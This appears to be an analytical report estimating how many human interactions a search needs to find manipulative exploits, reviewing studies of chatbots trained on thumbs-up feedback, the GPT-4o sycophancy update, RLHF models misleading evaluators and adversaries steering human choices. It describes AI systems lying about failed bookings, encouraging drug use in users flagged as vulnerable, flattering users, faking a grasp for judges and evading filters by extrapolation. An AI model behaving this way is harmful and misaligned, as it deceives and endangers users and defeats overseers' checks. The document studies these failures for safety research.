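An exploit that adds 50 points for only 2% of people raises the overall success rate by one point, from 10% to 11%. The rule then gives 16 × 0.105 × 0.895/0.01², or about 15,000 people per approach instead of 15. Dropping approaches early hardly helps, because the exploit now gets two successes in a row 1.2% of the time, compared with 1% for a dud.

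If the program can recognise vulnerable people before choosing what to show them, it needs to test only 15 of them. If they make up 2% of the population, about 750 people must visit to supply those 15. The other 735 can see the ordinary page, so they add time to the search but no interactions. An untargeted test needs a number of people proportional to 1/f², where f is the vulnerable share of the population, because the average effect d is proportional to f and the number of people needed is proportional to 1/d². With perfect recognition, the number who must visit grows only with 1/f.

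Identifying vulnerable people only roughly is useful too. Suppose the program knows a sign that marks 10% of people, including all the vulnerable ones. One in five marked people is then vulnerable, and the exploit raises the marked group's success rate from 10% to 20%. By the rule, the program needs about 200 marked people, so it has to encounter about 2,000 people in total.

The program can use such a sign only if it has learned that the sign matters. It may have learned this from other people's reactions, or it can record each person's age and device and the time of day, then look for patterns. A program with no prior knowledge can use the second method, but with hundreds of recorded traits, some will seem to matter by chance, so it has to retest those on new people. The result is a small model that predicts which approaches work on which people.

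Advertisers may get this kind of sorting without asking for it. According to the textbook page *A/B Testing Caution*, which summarises Braun and Schwartz (2025), online platforms deliver each ad to its own mix of users and keep adjusting that mix. This can show an exploit to the people it works on, but it also means the advertiser can't tell from the test whether the winning ad was more persuasive or just reached people who were easier to persuade.

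### How large the effects of real messages are

A search could need thousands of interactions or millions, depending on how strong the exploits are. The 50-point lift is a made-up figure, and field measurements of ordinary messages have found far smaller effects.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every experiment on candidate video ads that US campaigns ran on one testing platform in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The 146 experiments tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent saw either a campaign's ad or an unrelated public service announcement, chosen at random, then answered questions about the candidates. The average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

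The ads' true effects varied even less. After removing the noise, the researchers estimated standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three sets of races. (The first figure comes from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the article's 1.5.) If true effects in 2018 followed a bell curve, the best of that year's 137 ads would have moved voting intentions by about 6 points.

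Hewitt and his co-authors also summarise two other large collections. Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested 22 messages promoting flu vaccination and found effects of 1 to 3 points. Berman and Van den Bulte (2021) looked at 4,964 experiments on website design. The average effect was close to zero, and the standard deviation of the effects was 0.043 times that of the outcome.

Effects on sales are especially hard to measure. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) uses 25 online field experiments with large US retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. In a typical retail campaign, customers spent an average of $7, with a standard deviation of $75, because most bought nothing and a few bought a lot. A campaign that earned a good return of 25% would have raised spending by 35 cents per person. An experiment with 200,000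 people would miss an effect of that size 74% of the time. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment is more than 100 percentage points wide.

The table applies the rule to these measurements. For votes and vaccinations, the calculation assumes that people would split evenly without the message, which gives the largest number the rule can produce.

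| Effect to detect | Size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Website change one standard deviation better than average | 0.043 standard deviations | 8,700 |
| Flu vaccination message | 1 to 3 points | 40,000 to 4,400 |
| Average ad in 2020 races below the presidency, in a survey | 1.51 points | 17,500 |
| The same ad outside the survey | 0.015 points | 180 million |
| Retail campaign with a 25% return | $0.35 per person | 730,000 |

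The 1.51 points come from treating voting intention as a yes/no outcome. Hewitt and his co-authors estimated that effects outside the survey were about 100 times smaller, partly because ads fade from memory and reach people in other ways. Detecting them would therefore take about 10,000 times as many people. A searching system needs far fewer people if it learns from an answer given right after the message than if it learns from a vote or a purchase weeks later.

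Campaigns used far fewer people than the rule requires, on average between 348 and 717 per ad. But choosing an ad is easier than proving that it is better than the others, because choosing by a noisy test still yields good ads more often than chance. In simulations, Hewitt and his co-authors found that campaigns should spend 10% to 13% of their media budget on testing, and that a campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,000 votes by doing so. A blind search can likewise improve its approaches without certainty about any of them.

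None of these effects is close to 50 points, which is evidence that strong exploits are rare among the messages professionals write, but not that none exist. If one ad in 1,000 were a strong exploit, a random collection of 617 ads would contain none 54% of the time. The people who made these ads also had reasons to avoid outright deception that don't apply to a blind search.

Averages can also hide exploits. An average effect of one point could mean that a message works slightly on everyone, or that it raises the success rate by 50 points in 2% of people. Hewitt and his co-authors found similar average effects for men and women and somewhat larger ones for political independents, which gives little sign of a small, highly vulnerable group. But their comparison would miss such a group if it cut across gender and party. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla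 and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact almost never persuades a meaningful number of voters in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat. They still recommend experiments to find the voters who can be persuaded.

An exploit can also be profitable long before anyone could recognise it. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each person it wins over. It breaks even if it wins over one person in 6,000.

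### Delayed outcomes and people who change

All of this assumes that the system quickly learns how each interaction went. Outcomes that arrive late are usually noisier, because more has happened to people in the meantime. In the Bing data, one measure of users' long-run engagement had a standard error more than five times that of the search success rate, so matching the success rate's precision takes about 30 times as many users. The long-run measures also had thinner tails, with exponents of about 4, so small tests lose their advantage. Bing's engineers consider the long-run measures more important but base most decisions on short-run ones, because changes in the long-run measures are so hard to detect.

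Delayed outcomes slow some searches more than others. Suppose each outcome takes a month to arrive. The program that drops approaches at their first failure can show all 2,780 to one person each in the first month. In the second month it can retry the roughly 280 that succeeded, and in the third it can retest the few that are left. A search that improves one page step by step has to wait a month at every step, because each step starts from the result of the last. A hundred steps would take more than eight years, however many subscribers the service had.

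Quick signals also favour exploits over honest approaches. The false countdown keeps subscribers today, but some will notice that their playlists were never in danger and cancel next week. The half-price offer may keep fewer people today but more after three months. A program that scores pages by same-day results will choose the countdown, while one that waits three months may choose the discount. Hewitt and his co-authors raise a similar problem with political ads. Some ads may persuade less at first but have more lasting effects, and tests that measure voting intentions straight away would miss them.

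People change after an interaction, so the same person can't keep serving as a fresh subject. The figure of 3,500 interactions in the worked example holds only if each person reacts as if they had never seen the other approaches. That is roughly true for a streaming service with new cancellations every day. The transit designer's dozen engineers, looking at its proposals once a week, would take between five and six years to provide 3,500 interactions. Long before that, they would have learned to distrust a trick they had caught once. They might also have become easier to fool, if they had come to check less after years of good designs.

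What persuades a whole population also changes. Hewitt and his co-authors tested whether features such as an ad's tone, messenger or use of facts predicted how persuasive it was. The features that went with stronger effects in one set of election races mostly failed to do so in the next. Results probably hold longer within an election, since ads on policy issues that did better in a first test also tended to do better when researchers repeated the test six months later.

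A search therefore has to finish before its early results go out of date. If an approach stays effective for six months, a service with 100,000 cancellations a month has 600,000 interactions to find and use it. That is more than enough to find an exploit that raises the success rate from 10% to 60%, but far too few to find one that raises it from 5% to 6%. The dozen engineers provide about 310 interactions in the same period, too few to find even the strong exploit unless the hit rate is much higher than 1 in 1,000.

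## What training on people's reactions has taken in practice

Several training runs have found ways to manipulate people after far fewer interactions than the millions a blind search can need. Nearly all of these runs began with a language model that had learned from human writing, so they mostly show how many interactions a search takes when it starts with much of the knowledge it needs.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

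The case that is easiest to count used *simulated users*, programs that stand in for people and react to what a system writes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn thumbs up from such users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The researchers chose four settings where they expected harmful replies to go down well:

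- In therapy, a user describes a problem such as gambling or violence and wants encouragement to carry on.
- In booking, a user asks for a flight, room, table or ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see.
- In advice, a user is undecided about something risky, such as skipping medication, and later reports how it went.
- In politics, a user asks a loaded question and likes answers that fit their ideology.

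Training proceeded in rounds:

1. The chatbot holds one conversation from each of 160 new opening situations per topic. Therapy has 12 topics, advice has eight, and booking and politics have four each.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth get a thumbs down. The training code ignores the rest.
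4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

Many training methods need people to compare two replies to the same message. KTO needs only individual replies marked good or bad, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from users. In early experiments, the researchers trained only on the best conversations. This gave similar results to KTO but seemed slower and less reliable.

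Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour, which became more extreme as training continued. It encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a food critic's visit. It told a user that it had booked an anniversary dinner even though the restaurant's reservation system was down. It reassured a transplant patient who was thinking of skipping the drug that prevents organ rejection.

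### From rounds to interactions

Williams and colleagues write that the chatbot learned these behaviours "within just a few iterations". A round of therapy takes 1,920 conversations (12 × 160), of which 240 get a thumb rating. A round of booking or politics takes 640, of which 80 are rated. If "a few iterations" means three to five rounds, harmful behaviour appeared after roughly 1,900 to 9,600 conversations and 240 to 1,200 ratings, depending on the setting.

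The paper's list of training parameters gives the 160 conversations as "per environment", which could mean per topic or for each of the four settings as a whole. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a post by the same researchers, mentions thousands of conversations in each round, which fits a count per topic better. If the 160 covered a whole setting, three to five rounds would take only 480 to 800 conversations.

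Repeated selection helps explain how so few conversations could be enough. Keeping the best sixteenth supplies 4 bits of selection (log₂ 16). If each round made the chatbot write only conversations like its previous best sixteenth, three rounds would supply 12 bits and five rounds would supply 20. A reply that the original model would write once in a million tries would then be typical after five rounds. Finding that reply by sampling from the original model would take a million conversations on average, while five rounds take at most 9,600.

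This works only if partly harmful replies already earn better ratings than harmless ones, so that each round has something to build on. The researchers had not assumed this, because their method explores only by random sampling and the replies that would earn the highest ratings often conflicted with the model's safety training. They suggest that KTO is good at learning how subtle changes to harmless replies raise the rating. Of the test problems, these exploits were more like OneMax, where every right setting improves the score, than like Needle.

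The experiment also did not need to test each approach on many people. It never used the same opening situation twice in a run, so each exact message went to one simulated user. The chatbot used the thumbs to learn a general tendency, such as agreeing with people's excuses, and every conversation in which it agreed or disagreed was evidence about that tendency.

### Finding the vulnerable 2%

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered that unrealistic for therapy, since many real people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they divided the therapy users into two groups. The vulnerable users wanted the chatbot to approve of their plans, and the chatbot saw notes describing them as gullible or dependent on it. The others wanted the chatbot to talk them out of their plans, and their notes described them as independent.

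Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice. After that training, the researchers showed it two nearly identical descriptions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered him help with the causes of his anger when he was described as independent, but when he was described as believing its advice was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

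A test that averages over all users would need about 15,000 people per approach to detect an exploit that works on 2% of them, but the chatbot could use the notes to tell vulnerable users from the rest. About 38 of the 1,920 conversations in each round were with vulnerable users. Each topic had 3,200 opening situations, enough for 20 rounds at 160 a round, so a complete run contained at most about 770 conversations with vulnerable users.

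Selecting the extremes also made those users count for more. Only 120 conversations in a round got a thumbs up. If vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, their 38 conversations, 2% of the total, could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the amount of harmful behaviour towards vulnerable users hardly depended on how common they were. The paper argues that the absolute number of such users matters, not their share, just as a language model can talk about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data. If so, a share of 0.1% might be enough for a model to learn the behaviour in a service with a million users, since that would be 1,000 vulnerable users, more than the experiment used.

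Further runs used equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, and varied the clues that distinguished them. In one, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another run, the openings were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only from what they said during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

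The favourite-colour result matters for blind search because the model learned from thumbs ratings alone that people who like red are easy to exploit. Nothing in human writing could have taught it that connection, though it could already write the encouraging messages.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

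Mixing in safety examples did make the chatbot look safer. The researchers ran a common test of whether a model changes its answers to please the user, on which a higher score means more flattery. The chatbot scored 0.14 before training and 0.21 after therapy training in which every user was vulnerable. With safety examples mixed in, the score fell to 0.06, although the chatbot still gave harmful advice in therapy. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the score was 0.13, so the test did not detect a change.

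The other method used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. For example, it told someone who was unsure about a film festival that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring.

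In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers' post suggests that slightly worse advice may have earned slightly better ratings among the conversations that passed the filter, and that the chatbot may have extended this pattern to advice much worse than any it had learned from. If so, a system can learn an exploit without getting a reaction to it, by extrapolating from reactions to milder messages. Counting only the exploits that people saw would then leave out much of the search.

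### How simulated users differ from people

No real users took part in this experiment, and the simulated ones made the search easier in several ways.

The simulated users' ratings contained very little noise, because the researchers averaged the ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulated user gave each one, instead of having it pick one. A real person's thumbs-up or thumbs-down also depends on mood, attention and whether they notice the button, so the same training would probably need more ratings if they came from real people.

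The simulated users also reacted more often than real people might. The experiment assumed that one conversation in eight would get a thumbs rating. If real users rated only one in 100, collecting the 240 ratings for a round of training in the therapy setting would take 24,000 conversations.

In every setting except advice, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user, and the researchers were training the same model as the chatbot. Because the chatbot started as the same model as its simulated user, it may have had less to learn about that user than it would about real people.

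The simulated users' instructions also determined what they were vulnerable to. In the over-spending topic, vulnerable users were told to want approval for overspending. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would reward a reply that gave such approval. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. They expect at least a small minority of real users to give feedback of this kind, and point out that nobody can see what a booking tool did.

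### Real users, longer chats and flattery

Commercial chatbots have learned from real users' reactions too. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe work at Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app. They left GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, unchanged and trained a second model to predict which replies would keep users engaged. A program derived the training labels from users' behaviour. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message and rejected those with low predicted scores, a form of best-of-n sampling.

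The company tested versions on groups of 10,000 new users. The average conversation became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. By the rule of thumb for comparing two groups, 10,000 people in each are enough to detect a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, so companies with a service this large can detect even weak effects.

People also talk longer to a chatbot they find more interesting, so longer conversations aren't necessarily a sign of manipulation. "Stayed" on the cancellation page has the same weakness as a measure. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do highly harmful things come from some of the only platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. They think the training could have contributed, but they do not claim to have shown that it did.

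The clearest case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because it had done well in A/B tests.

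This case shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users can push a widely used model towards telling people what they want to hear. We don't know from this case how many ratings that took. We also can't isolate their effect, because OpenAI combined them with other rewards and changed the balance between them.

### Judges who could not see everything

Most developers train language models on the judgements of paid evaluators, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model usually learns from a program's estimate of those judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way to answer questions and write code, then had people evaluate the results. The models had become better at persuading evaluators to accept wrong answers.

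To find out whether the original reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on a perfect reward. A question-answering model was rewarded only if its answer was correct, and a programming model only if its program passed every test. The answers became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question task, the model was not rewarded for good explanations, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure".

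Both kinds of training began with language models that had learned from human writing, but only training on the imperfect reward taught them to mislead evaluators. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also gave mostly good advice until it received thumbs-up ratings for bad advice. In these experiments, knowledge of people probably made exploits quick to learn, but the reward led the models to use them.

In an older experiment, the systems started without any knowledge of people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained them to play Atari games and move simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict those choices, and the system learned to behave in ways the program predicted people would prefer. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about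 an hour of one person's time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours. If each comparison takes five seconds, a person can make about 720 in an hour.

In a well-known exploit from the same line of work, a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. People approved clips that they would have rejected if they had seen the scene from the side.

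The hand's movements could fool its judges even though it had no model of them. The judges saw a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen, so moving in front of an object could look like gripping it, and was much easier. This is the situation that Kumar and Garrabrant consider most dangerous. Such exploits were so common among the movements the hand could make that its hit rate was probably far higher than 1 in 1,024.

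### What the counts measure

| Case | Knowledge at the start | Signal | Amount of feedback | People | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, all users vulnerable | Human writing and safety training | Thumbs up or down | About 1,900 to 9,600 conversations, with 240 to 1,200 thumbs | Simulated | To encourage harmful choices and lie about bookings |
| Williams and colleagues, 2% vulnerable | The same | The same | At most about 770 conversations with vulnerable users | Simulated | To encourage harmful choices in vulnerable users only |
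| Irvine and colleagues | Human writing | Labels derived from users' behaviour | Test groups of 10,000 users | Real | To hold conversations up to 70% longer |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Human writing and earlier training | Thumbs, combined with other rewards | Unknown | Real | To flatter users and validate their doubts and anger |
| Wen and colleagues | Human writing | A computed stand-in for approval | Automatic scoring during training | Real evaluators afterwards | To make wrong answers convincing |
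| Christiano and colleagues | Nothing about people | Choices between two clips | About an hour of human time for a new behaviour | Real | New movements, and in one case a fake grasp |

The amounts in the table measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Chai, for example, used 10,000 users to compare finished versions of the chatbot, not to train one. The hour in the last row is the time needed for new behaviours in general, not specifically for the robot hand.

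Only the last row resembles a search that started with no knowledge of people. In the other rows, a language model wrote the messages. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already write a reassuring reply to a frightened patient, and only small changes were needed to make that reply reassure the patient about skipping the drug instead of taking it. A program that shuffled words at random would have learned nothing from the same ratings, because almost all its messages would have been gibberish. Every simulated user would have given those messages the lowest rating, so the best sixteenth would have been no better than the worst.

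The training was close to blind search, but the model had already learned a lot about people. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots a private space for reasoning, which the chatbots had not had during training. One chatbot wrote there that a user depended too much on its guidance and would take its words as absolute truth, then planned to approve his drug use. This suggests that it could choose a message based on the user's vulnerability. However, the researchers found that such reasoning was mostly invented justification for whatever training had rewarded, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbot makes its choices.

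So the low counts don't show that a blind search for a persuasive message takes few interactions. But the robot hand shows that a system can fool people without knowing anything about them, if they can't see what they are judging. The transit designer's dozen engineers would need about three years to provide 1,900 interactions, while one engineer comparing short clips could provide 720 in an hour.

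## The same target with and without a model of it

Researchers would have to run a blind search and a model-based search on the same kind of people, with the same goal, to separate the information a system starts with about people from the information it gets from their reactions. Several experiments come close, but each either lacks one of the two searches or measures it only in simulation.

### Practising on recorded players

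Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people's choices in simple games. A small neural network first learns from records of a game to predict each player's next move. A second program, the adversary, then plays against that network many times and learns to steer it. Finally, the adversary plays against new people. The researchers considered training the adversary directly on people, but called this "unfeasible" because people respond slowly and the training needs many examples.

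In the choice task, a player clicks one of two squares on each of 100 turns and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each click, the adversary decides which squares would pay. It tries to get the player to click one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't simply put more rewards on the target.

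The network learned from the games of 484 people. The adversary then played against 157 new people, who clicked the target 70% of the time. It usually rewarded the target heavily at the start. Once a player had settled on the target, it used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to click there. If the player clicked the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

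The response task has 350 turns. The player presses the space bar when a common shape appears and holds back when a rare one does. The adversary controls only the order of the shapes, and the common one always makes up 90% of them. The network learned from 770 people, and 139 new people then played the adversary's version. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order. The adversary had learned to put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when players make more mistakes, but not all of them, because that would have made players more careful.

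That effect is small, but this adversary is the only one of these programs that worked without any feedback from the people it was used on. In the choice task, the program adjusted to each player's clicks.

The trust game has ten rounds. In each round the player receives 20 units of money and can hand some of it to the adversary. The experimenter triples that amount, and the adversary returns none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. The network learned from 232 people who had played against random repayments. The researchers then trained a greedy adversary to keep as much money as possible and a fair one to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible. The greedy adversary played 209 people and earned more than an adversary that repaid at random. The fair adversary played 155 people and left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings. The greedy adversary repaid generously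 in the early rounds to win the player's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

### What the recordings saved

The adversaries trained for much longer than people had played for the recordings. For the choice task, the researchers trained 18 versions of the adversary for up to 900,000 steps each and assessed them after every 100,000. If a step is one simulated choice, a single run used between 100,000 and 900,000 choices, as many as 1,000 to 9,000 people would make. The recordings came from 484 people, so by this estimate the network simulated 2 to 19 times as many people as it had learned from.

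The ratio is much higher if it includes the work of choosing the best version. Each assessment took 2,000 simulated games, which makes 324,000 games across all versions, or about 670 for every recorded game. Participants received $0.40 each before bonuses, so playing 324,000 games with people would have cost about $130,000. A single run with 9,000 people would have cost $3,600. A company could easily afford the single run, so "unfeasible" applies more to a university laboratory than to a business with many users.

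In the trust game, one run took between 200,000 and a million steps, while the recordings contained only 2,320 rounds. On the same assumption, the network replaced roughly 90 to 430 times as much human play as it had learned from. It had only three memory cells, compared with ten for the choice task, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues.

These ratios measure the saving against one training method, which uses a lot of examples. They would be smaller against a blind search that learned more from each person.

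### The same task with an idea about people

The choice task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Entrants proposed ways to place the rewards, and the organisers tried them on people. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each square in advance, too many to try them all.

Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tested a few methods on simulated players. These players used Q-learning, a standard model in which a player keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives and tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. A designer who knew this could search for the best fixed schedule, or train a program that adapted to each player's clicks. For comparison, Dan and Loewenstein also tried a rule of thumb (the target option's rewards come first and the other option's last) and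 schedules designed for CATIE, a different model of learning.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a different kind of entry, based on the idea that people like regularity rather than on a quantitative model of choice. The program rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, then every fourth, as long as the player kept clicking there. A click on the other square broke the pattern. The program placed many of that square's rewards on turns when the player was likely to stay with the target. In a test on 262 people, it steered players more strongly than any other entry did.

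| Method | Players | Clicks on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, fixed schedule | Simulated Q-learners | 55% |
| Correct model, fixed schedule | Simulated Q-learners | 64% |
| Correct model, adapting to each player | Simulated Q-learners | 70% |
| Wrong model, fixed schedule | Simulated Q-learners | 53% |
| Wrong model, adapting to each player | Simulated Q-learners | 52% |
| Network trained on 484 people, adapting (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 157 people | 70% |
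| Attraction to patterns, adapting (Shani-Narkiss and colleagues) | 262 people | 69.8% |

The experiments in the last two rows used the same rules and recruited people through the same online marketplace at different times. An idea from psychology worked as well as a network trained on 484 people's games. Neither method was a blind search, because both drew on earlier observations of people. But the result shows that a short description of a human tendency can be as useful as hundreds of recorded games.

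It also cost the players money. They wanted as many rewards as possible, but the pattern drew many of them into a way of playing that earned fewer. Those who split their clicks fairly evenly between the squares earned 28 rewards on average, while the rest earned 24.6.

The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), reached a different conclusion in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, reporting that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in this task. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier paper by the organisers as covering only schedules fixed in advance. If the 2025 paper has the same scope, both claims can be true, because the pattern program adapted to each player. The better of its two versions beat the best fixed schedule by between 3 and 8 percentage points. Some of that lead probably came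 from adapting, which added 6 points for the simulated players when the model was correct.

AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the organisers' paper, states that the most effective schedule used CATIE and clearly beat those based on Q-learning. CATIE was the wrong model in the simulation only because the simulated players were Q-learners. Simulation could not have shown which model described people better. The organisers needed more than 3,000 participants to compare the entries.

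No one ran a blind search on people in this task, but the results allow a rough estimate of how many people it would need. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, which means that players' shares of target clicks had a standard deviation of about 17 points. By the rule of thumb for comparing two groups, detecting an improvement of 5 points takes about 190 people per schedule. If a blind search has to find four such improvements to get from 50% to 70%, and one change in ten is an improvement, it would try 40 changes on 190 people each, or 7,600 people in all. The one in ten is a guess, and dropping bad changes early would lower the total. The 7,600 is within the range of 1,000 to 9,000 people estimated from the simulated training.

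### Misleading a team in a trivia game

The models in the choice task predicted one person at a time. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an AI assistant that misleads a group. Teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions. In each round, they answered individually, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

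For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In each of the remaining 15, it chose whether to lie, which meant backing the team's most accurate member so far when that member was wrong. Frequent lying does more damage in the short run but loses the team's trust. The 15 choices make 32,768 possible sequences, and each team can play only one, so the assistant used a model of the team's trust to simulate the results of each choice.

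Twelve teams faced an assistant with a model built by hand from psychological research. The model assumed that trust depends on how many right and wrong answers people have seen from each other and from the assistant, and after round ten it adjusted the weight of each count to fit the team. The other 13 teams faced an assistant with a small neural network that had learned from data how teams divide their points.

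Scores fell under both assistants, but the fall was statistically significant with the learned model (p < 0.01) and not with the hand-built one (p = 0.12). The difference between the two was also significant (p < 0.05). From the start, the hand-built model had predicted how teams would divide their points less accurately than an assumption of equal shares.

The two assistants differed in more than their models, however. The one with the hand-built model planned to the end of the game, while the other looked only five rounds ahead, and they scored success differently. The experiment also measured each team against its own first ten rounds, so tiredness might explain part of the fall, though not the difference between the assistants. No team faced an assistant that lied at random, so the experiment compares two models but doesn't show what an assistant could do without one.

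Teams learned to distrust the assistant with the learned model and gave its answers fewer and fewer points, but by then it had lowered their scores. Musaffar and colleagues point out that their method needs a game like trivia, where everyone finds out immediately who was right.

### Two analogues: neurons and image classifiers

Researchers have more experience running both kinds of search on targets other than human decisions, such as neurons and image classifiers. These searches are only analogues of persuasion because, unlike those targets, a person can become suspicious of whoever is testing them and will tolerate far fewer attempts.

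For neurons, the goal is an image that makes a particular cell in a monkey's visual system fire strongly. One method is to show the monkey a set of images, measure the cell's response to each, and breed new images from the most successful ones. Carlos Ponce and colleagues did this in 2019. In *XDream* (2020), Xiao and Kreiman evaluated the method on artificial neurons because the same experiments would have been prohibitive with real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues replaced people with a network for much the same reason.

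The search that evolves the images isn't completely blind, because it starts with some knowledge. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior* explains that the neural network generating the images had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network therefore produces contours, textures and parts of objects, whereas setting each pixel at random would produce only visual noise. The chatbots that learned from thumbs-up ratings also started with knowledge from earlier training.

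*Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a model instead. The researchers designed images using a neural network that predicts activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, then showed the finished images to monkeys. The images were meant to push single recording sites beyond their usual maximum, or to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and they produced the patterns the researchers wanted. Networks of this kind train on more than a million labelled images, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. That training didn't involve the monkeys, but people had to label the images.

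An attacker trying to fool an image classifier alters a picture slightly so that the program labels a cat as a truck, for example. The attacker can send altered pictures to the program and keep the alterations that bring it closer to the mistake. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values to adjust. If the bound that Duchi and colleagues proved for smooth problems applied here, a search that uses only outcomes would need up to 150,000 times as many steps as one that can calculate the effect of each change. In practice the factor is probably much smaller, because many different alterations would work.

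Alternatively, the attacker can do those calculations on a substitute, a program of their own that does the same job, and send the target only the finished picture. This needs one interaction if the two programs share the weakness, and fails otherwise.

People share some of these weaknesses. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that pictures altered to mislead image classifiers could also sway human viewers. The classifiers served as a substitute for people, so designing the alterations required no human trials. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that such alterations can influence human perception, but found that the attack loses most of its strength when used on people instead of machines.

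### When the human data was collected

How many human interactions a model saves depends on whether previously recorded ones count. The adversary in the choice task needed data from 484 people, whose games other researchers had recorded and published before Dezfouli and colleagues began. One could include those people in the total because the adversary's skill came from them, or exclude them because training the adversary required no new contact with anyone.

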